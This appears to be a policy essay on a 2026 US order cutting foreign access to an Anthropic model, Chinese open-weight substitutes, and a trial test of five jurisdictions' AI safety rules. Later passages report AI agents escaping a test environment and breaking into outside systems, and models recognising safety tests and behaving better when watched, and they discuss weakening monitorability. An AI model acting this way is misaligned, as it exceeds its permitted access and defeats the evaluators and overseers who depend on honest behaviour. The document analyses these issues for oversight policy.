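Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company thought the weakness was narrow, and said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new frontier model releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute. Anthropic later tested older and smaller models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and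 found that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report.

If so, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 kept very little from them. The government still had some reason for concern. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 was much more dangerous than the models Anthropic compared it with, and a small weakness in those safeguards might have led to a larger one. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a general way around the safeguards of such models. But that is a reason to restrict the model for everyone until the developer has fixed it, whereas the letter would have let Americans keep using it.

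An earlier quarrel with Anthropic made the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that nobody outside the government knew why the government had singled out Anthropic, and that officials could end the speculation by publicly explaining what the threat was and what steps would remove it.

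### No country could qualify

Lutnick's letter set no criteria for foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but British users lost access along with everyone else. The exemption of 26 June depended on a person's employer, so a French engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 again but France's cyber-defence agency could not.

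Foreign governments also had little influence over how the order ended. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France during the shutdown, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that they did not discuss the order. Anthropic got the order lifted by changing its filter and making promises to Washington. No country had to change its laws, and doing so would not have restored its access.

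The Commerce Department could instead have published a country test in 2025. A country might have qualified if it prosecuted AI-assisted cyberattacks, had an institute able to test frontier models, and required cloud companies to verify their customers. On 12 June the department could then have suspended service to countries that failed the test and asked Anthropic to monitor customers in the others more closely. Ministers would have known in advance which institutions protected their country's access, as in Britain, or which ones they needed to build, as in Brazil.

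A country test would have required Anthropic to know where its customers were based, which is easier to check than the nationality of every employee using the model. An attacker in a country that failed the test could still have opened an account through a company in one that passed. The test would also have been a poor response to the weakness itself, because a faulty safeguard is equally faulty in every country and a good foreign regulator can't repair it. A country test is better suited to deciding who gets lasting access to a model like Mythos 5 than to handling an emergency.

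As with chips, Washington would also have had to ask other countries for rules it lacked at home. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that, without a comprehensive federal AI law, the government has to improvise with export controls and similar powers. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary system for officials to examine new models before release, but the threshold for inclusion is classified, according to RUSI. Foreign governments therefore can't write laws to match it. RUSI contrasts this secrecy with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when European officials may demand information about a model and evaluate it.

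Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that producing countries publish their criteria for restricting a model and give priority to allied cyber agencies and infrastructure operators when they do so. They also advise dependent countries to negotiate for advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies. These measures would make access more reliable, but an exception for allies would still be based on a country's alliance rather than its safety rules.

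### The reaction in France and other allied countries

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. *Dependence Day?*, by the French advisory body Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, similarly called the episode a wake-up call for Europe. It described the order as part of an American strategy of technological containment that had previously relied mainly on controls over Nvidia's best chips.

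Around the same time, the European Commission announced a package to promote European technology, and British companies including BAE Systems said they would design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI thinks the shutdown added to the pressure for such projects. The shutdown can hardly have been their main cause, since plans of this size take months to prepare. The think tank CEPA reported that customers in Europe and Asia were looking for less erratic suppliers, and predicted that the United States would struggle to regain their trust.

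Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access that another government can revoke pushes states to build their own capability. Attackers can get a model nearly as good by downloading one or by opening an account under a false identity. A country that loses its American models may therefore have to defend its hospitals and power stations with weaker AI than the attackers are using. They admit that the June order may be an aberration, but think that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works. Some early support for this came on 26 June, when another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had told officials who they were.

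But very few countries could build a substitute at the frontier. All fifty top-ranked models come from the United States or China, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single large training run to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. New data centres don't necessarily make a country independent either. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

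Their more modest advice is for governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model on domestic servers for essential work. If there were another shutdown, a country would still have a model, though a worse one. These measures would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Chinese open-weight models as a substitute

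The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in July 2026 British and American government testers measured how well one of them could substitute for American models in cyber work. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with the leading American models on two tests. In the first, ExploitBench, each model had to develop attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. In the second, each model had to break into a simulated company network, which a human expert would need about twenty hours to do completely. The American average for ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

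| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best |

The gap is large, but it matters less to someone who can keep trying. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10), roughly the same as a single attempt by the best American model. On a real network, failed attempts might alert defenders, but the simulation had no defenders. The one-in-ten rate is also uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

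The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The table is therefore a fair guide to what a cyber agency would lose without a model like Mythos 5, but it overstates the loss to an ordinary customer, because the public versions refuse many of these tasks.

The gap was much smaller for other kinds of work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in tests of designing web pages and other visible parts of software. It also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship, in a broader comparison of text answers, and cost 40 per cent less.

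In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI could not yet tell whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump American models made in April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared.

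According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer had reported by September that the newest model from Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee concluded that the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Five months is within the range AISI had already measured, so the result suggests that the usual delay held even for a very large jump in capability.

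The delay may grow again. A Mozilla report in September put Chinese open-weight models four months behind overall, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers.

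### What a few months' lead is worth

A country that adopts safety rules in return for American models does so mainly for this lead. Suppose that each month of lead gives the country 5 units of benefit and the rules impose a burden of 30. The government would reject the rules for a five-month lead, which is worth 25, but accept them for a nine-month lead, which is worth 45, provided it trusts Washington to keep the models available. The June order damaged that trust, and a government that expects further shutdowns might refuse even with a nine-month lead.

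Open-weight models aren't a perfectly secure alternative. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a country without good chips may still depend on an American licence. The House committee reports that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A government can keep the current version of a model by storing the weights, but it may not get the next one.

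Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that such controls may eventually fail, as American restrictions on encryption did in the 1990s, but point out that a country could lose access for months or years before that happens. A condition on access could therefore still influence a government that needs the best models for cyber defence, though it would have much less influence on one that is content with last spring's models.

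The move to open-weight models also reduces safety. When Anthropic learned of the weakness in Fable 5, it could change the filter for every user at once. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and the House committee says a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove Zhipu's safeguards. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban on foreign access to American models would not have stopped those attacks, but it could have deprived the banks of better models for their defence.

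## Testing current AI safety rules for adequacy

None of the American measures on chips and models required an official to decide whether another country's AI safety rules were good enough. A trial assessment of five jurisdictions can illustrate what that decision would involve. It uses only the laws and commitments that existed in early December 2026, whereas a real assessor would also interview regulators and read their files.

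### A six-item checklist

1. Must developers of the most capable models assess severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and reduce them?
2. Must they protect their models' weights from theft?
3. Must they report serious incidents to the authorities?
4. Is there a supervisor independent of the developers and of ministers who want the industry to grow?
5. Has the supervisor penalised anyone for breaking the safety rules?
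6. Does the law control onward access, so that chips, weights or rented computing power don't pass to a developer in a country that would fail?

A binding duty counts as a "yes", a duty that covers only part of the problem as a "partly", and a voluntary promise as a "no". For penalties, the country must point to an actual case of enforcement, because the FATF's history suggests that laws spread much faster than enforcement does.

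### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such risk. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them and their hardware from attack, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It gives developers two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious security breach such as stolen weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, finds that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

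The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), which went to more than thirty developers (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). These requests are enforcement steps but not penalties.

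Two incidents that summer exposed a possible gap in the EU's AI Act. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these cases. One likely difficulty is that Article 2 excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and a reporting duty is much less useful if the most alarming incidents happen before it applies. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

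The AI Office is also part of the Commission, which negotiates trade deals and promotes European AI companies. It is rated only "partly" because it is independent of the developers but not of politics.

### California, New York and the federal accord

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights, but they decide how much risk is acceptable. They must also report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

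California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01 per cent of revenue, while the EU could fine the same company $300 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS notes that legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluation from both bills before they became law. Illinois has since approved a bill that contains one. All three laws are vulnerable because a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House later asked Congress to override them.

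At the federal level, AI companies have only made promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord under which each company would monitor its models' dangerous capabilities, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the work (Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

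The accord therefore includes the outside audits that California and New York dropped, but no one can fine a company for ignoring it. A foreign assessor would have even less information for assessing the government's separate voluntary system for reviewing new models. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging the president to publish that system.

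After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a state may also be better able than the federal government to provide an independent supervisor. In September, two senators proposed an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A president could probably dismiss the board's members at will, but can't dismiss California's attorney general, whom the state's voters elect.

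### China

China has no general AI law, although the government put one in its legislative plans in 2023. Its main rules for models are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures deal mainly with the output that the public sees, including political content. They don't apply to a model that a company keeps for internal use, even though that model might be its most dangerous one.

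China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to protect their networks, and separate measures from 2025 require them to report serious cyber incidents. These rules would cover some thefts of model weights, but not a model that gives good advice on making a pathogen. The Cyberspace Administration, which leads enforcement, is a party and state body and is not independent of the government.

In June 2025, however, it announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 offending AI products in a single campaign. That is a far more active record than the EU's or California's, but the campaign concerned abuses such as fake images, not catastrophic risks.

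### Britain and Singapore

Britain's AISI, a research organisation inside a ministry, has one of the world's most capable groups of government testers, but Britain has no frontier AI law for them to enforce. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" but hopes that best practice will later inform formal standards. Companies have made promises, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that twenty of them signed in connection with the 2024 Seoul summit, but Britain can't penalise a company that breaks them.

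Singapore had about 1.4 gigawatts of data centres in 2024 but has no frontier developer. Its 2024 governance framework for generative AI is voluntary, and its Cybersecurity Act imposes security and reporting duties mainly on the owners of designated critical systems. Chin and colleagues note that Singapore also signed the Seoul Declaration, in which eleven signatories supported cooperation and compatible AI governance.

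For a country like Singapore, onward access matters more than the other five items, because the dangerous model would belong to a foreign customer. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act restricts exports of listed goods and technology, but such a law is much harder to apply to a customer who rents chips without moving them abroad.

The other jurisdictions have similar laws: the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, the American Export Administration Regulations, China's Export Control Law and Britain's Export Control Order. The American rules go furthest because of the November restrictions on rented chips, but they depend on where a customer has its headquarters rather than on how its country regulates AI.

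### Results of the trial

| Item | EU | United States | China | Britain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk duties | Yes: AI Act, Art. 55 | Yes, for the largest developers: SB 53, § 22757.12 | Partly: Interim Measures, Art. 17 | No: Seoul commitments are voluntary | No: 2024 framework is voluntary |
| Security of weights | Yes: AI Act, Art. 55 | Partly: SB 53, § 22757.12 (company's own plan) | Partly: Cybersecurity Law | No: Seoul commitments are voluntary | Partly: Cybersecurity Act (designated systems) |
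| Incident reporting | Yes: AI Act, Art. 55 | Yes: SB 53, § 22757.13 | Partly: 2025 cyber-incident measures | No: AISI's October statement creates no duty | Partly: Cybersecurity Act (designated systems) |
| Independent supervisor | Partly: AI Act, Arts. 88–93 | Partly: SB 53, § 22757.15 (attorney general) | No: Interim Measures, Art. 16 | No: AISI's October statement disclaims mandates | No: 2024 framework creates none |
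| Penalties applied | Not shown: AI Act, Art. 101 allows fines | Not shown: SB 53, § 22757.15 allows fines | Partly: 2025 campaign, mostly on content | No: Seoul commitments carry none | No: 2024 framework carries none |
| Onward access | Partly: Dual-Use Regulation | Partly: Export Administration Regulations | Partly: Export Control Law | Partly: Export Control Order | Partly: Strategic Goods (Control) Act |

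Once New York's law takes effect, the state's entries would be much the same as California's. The federal accord is voluntary, so it does not change any of these entries.

### Who passes depends on the test

If the EU required foreign rules to be identical to its own, all four foreign candidates would fail. For example, the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations has duties under Article 55, but the model falls below California's threshold. California and New York would also fail each other's test, because California allows 15 days to report most incidents and New York allows three. The test would also reject a better law, such as one that added an annual outside audit of every developer to the EU's rules. Requiring identical rules lets an official compare two texts quickly and leaves little room to favour an ally, but a government can easily copy a text and leave it unenforced.

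A minimum standard is easier to meet. One version would require binding duties on risk, security and incidents for the largest developers, and an authority with the power to fine them. California meets that standard today, and New York should meet it in January. An assessor could approve individual states without approving the whole United States, since the GDPR already allows an adequacy finding for a single territory. China fails because its assessments focus on content, although a lenient assessor might approve it. Britain and Singapore fail outright.

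Britain's failure is awkward, because AISI's testers probably know much more about frontier models than the staff of California's attorney general do. A law can also meet the floor and still have gaps. A well-funded start-up with revenue of $100 million could train a model above California's computing threshold and still avoid the law's main duties, which makes California attractive for regime shopping. If the floor required a penalty for breaking the safety rules, none of the five could yet show that it passed.

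The third option is to require equivalent outcomes. The EU court's test of essential equivalence for data covers both law and practice. A purely outcome-based version would require only that a country's developers and data centres cause as little severe harm as the EU's. Britain and Singapore, which do not meet the floor, would do very well on this test because neither has produced a frontier model that could cause a catastrophe. But that record would give no assurance of safety if a foreign developer rented chips in Singapore next month.

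The United States would also have a reasonable claim to equivalence, since Europeans and Americans mostly use the same American models. But American developers must follow EU rules to sell those models in Europe, so their results may partly reflect EU law. If the Commission accepted American oversight as equivalent and stopped applying its own, the outcomes that had justified the decision might get worse.

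### Can anyone measure the outcomes?

Severe accidents are too rary to rank countries by, and gathering enough data would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen. Suppose a well-regulated developer has a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic incident each year, and a badly regulated one has a 10 per cent chance. If each country has five developers, the well-regulated country has a 74 per cent chance of no catastrophic incident over three years (0.98^15), and the badly regulated country still has a 21 per cent chance (0.9^15).

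Tests of safeguards give quicker results. AISI's testers needed only minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules but several hours for a later generation, about a 40-fold improvement, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested in some way, and protection varied between companies. That variation makes it harder to judge a country, because an average could hide one developer whose safeguards barely work.

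Nobody has settled what test result would be good enough. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI, and AISI acknowledges that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. In a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, China nonetheless set a threshold, expecting models to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tries twenty times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. A threshold that is adequate for politically embarrassing questions could therefore be useless against a persistent user who wants help with a biological weapon.

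Evaluators also depend on developers' cooperation. The American government's testing centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and AISI also works with companies by consent. A developer that expects a bad result can refuse to take part, so published results may come disproportionately from the more careful companies. The EU is better placed because Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model. Bot Mutiny reports that Commission officials sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient.

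Even full access may not be enough if the model behaves differently under test. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The rate of bad behaviour that a tester measures is then

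m = r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the share of tests the model recognises, a is its rate of bad behaviour when it recognises a test, and b is its rate the rest of the time. Take a model that misbehaves 10 per cent of the time in ordinary use and 1 per cent of the time when it knows it is being tested. If it never recognises a test, the tester measures the true 10 per cent. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the tester measures 1.9 per cent. The country's score has improved fivefold, although its models are exactly as dangerous as before.

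Governments could rely more on monitoring models in use, but this is getting harder too, so an assessor can't assume that it will make up for unreliable tests. In December 2026 AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which examines how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Based on tests of frontier models before release, Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI had warned in May, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that pre-release audits, monitoring and incident investigations might all become harder.

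### Judging the process first

A government can assess foreign AI safety rules before it can measure their outcomes. ICAO audits aviation regulators without waiting for accidents, and an AI assessor could similarly check whether a developer carried out its risk assessment before release, who can copy the model's weights, how long an incident report took to reach the regulator, and whether the regulator ever made a company change its plans. Documents and witnesses can answer these questions. Some of the evidence could exist soon. Under the accord's deadlines, by February 2027 anyone with access to the six companies could check whether each has an auditor and minimum internal standards.

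There is good reason to begin adequacy tests with process standards. This approach favours the EU and California over countries that rely on promises. Britain could also realistically qualify by turning AISI's voluntary arrangements into legal duties, without first proving that its oversight prevents disasters.

But developers can keep following a required process long after it has stopped working. Suppose a standard requires them to have a monitor read their agents' written reasoning. An auditor could confirm every month that the monitor was running, even as the reasoning revealed less and less about what the agents were doing. Taylor and colleagues give good reasons to worry about this.

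Auditors could test the controls directly. They might plant 100 forbidden actions in an agent's records and count how many the developer's monitor catches. If it catches 92 in January and 71 in June, the developer should lose its certificate until it has fixed the monitor, even if its paperwork is in order. The agent's ability to recognise tests matters less in this approach, because the auditors are testing the monitor. If the monitor is a language model, it might still learn to spot planted cases, so they would have to resemble real ones closely.

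A foreign government would also need to see the results. Under the American accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and a government in Brussels or London has no right to read their findings.
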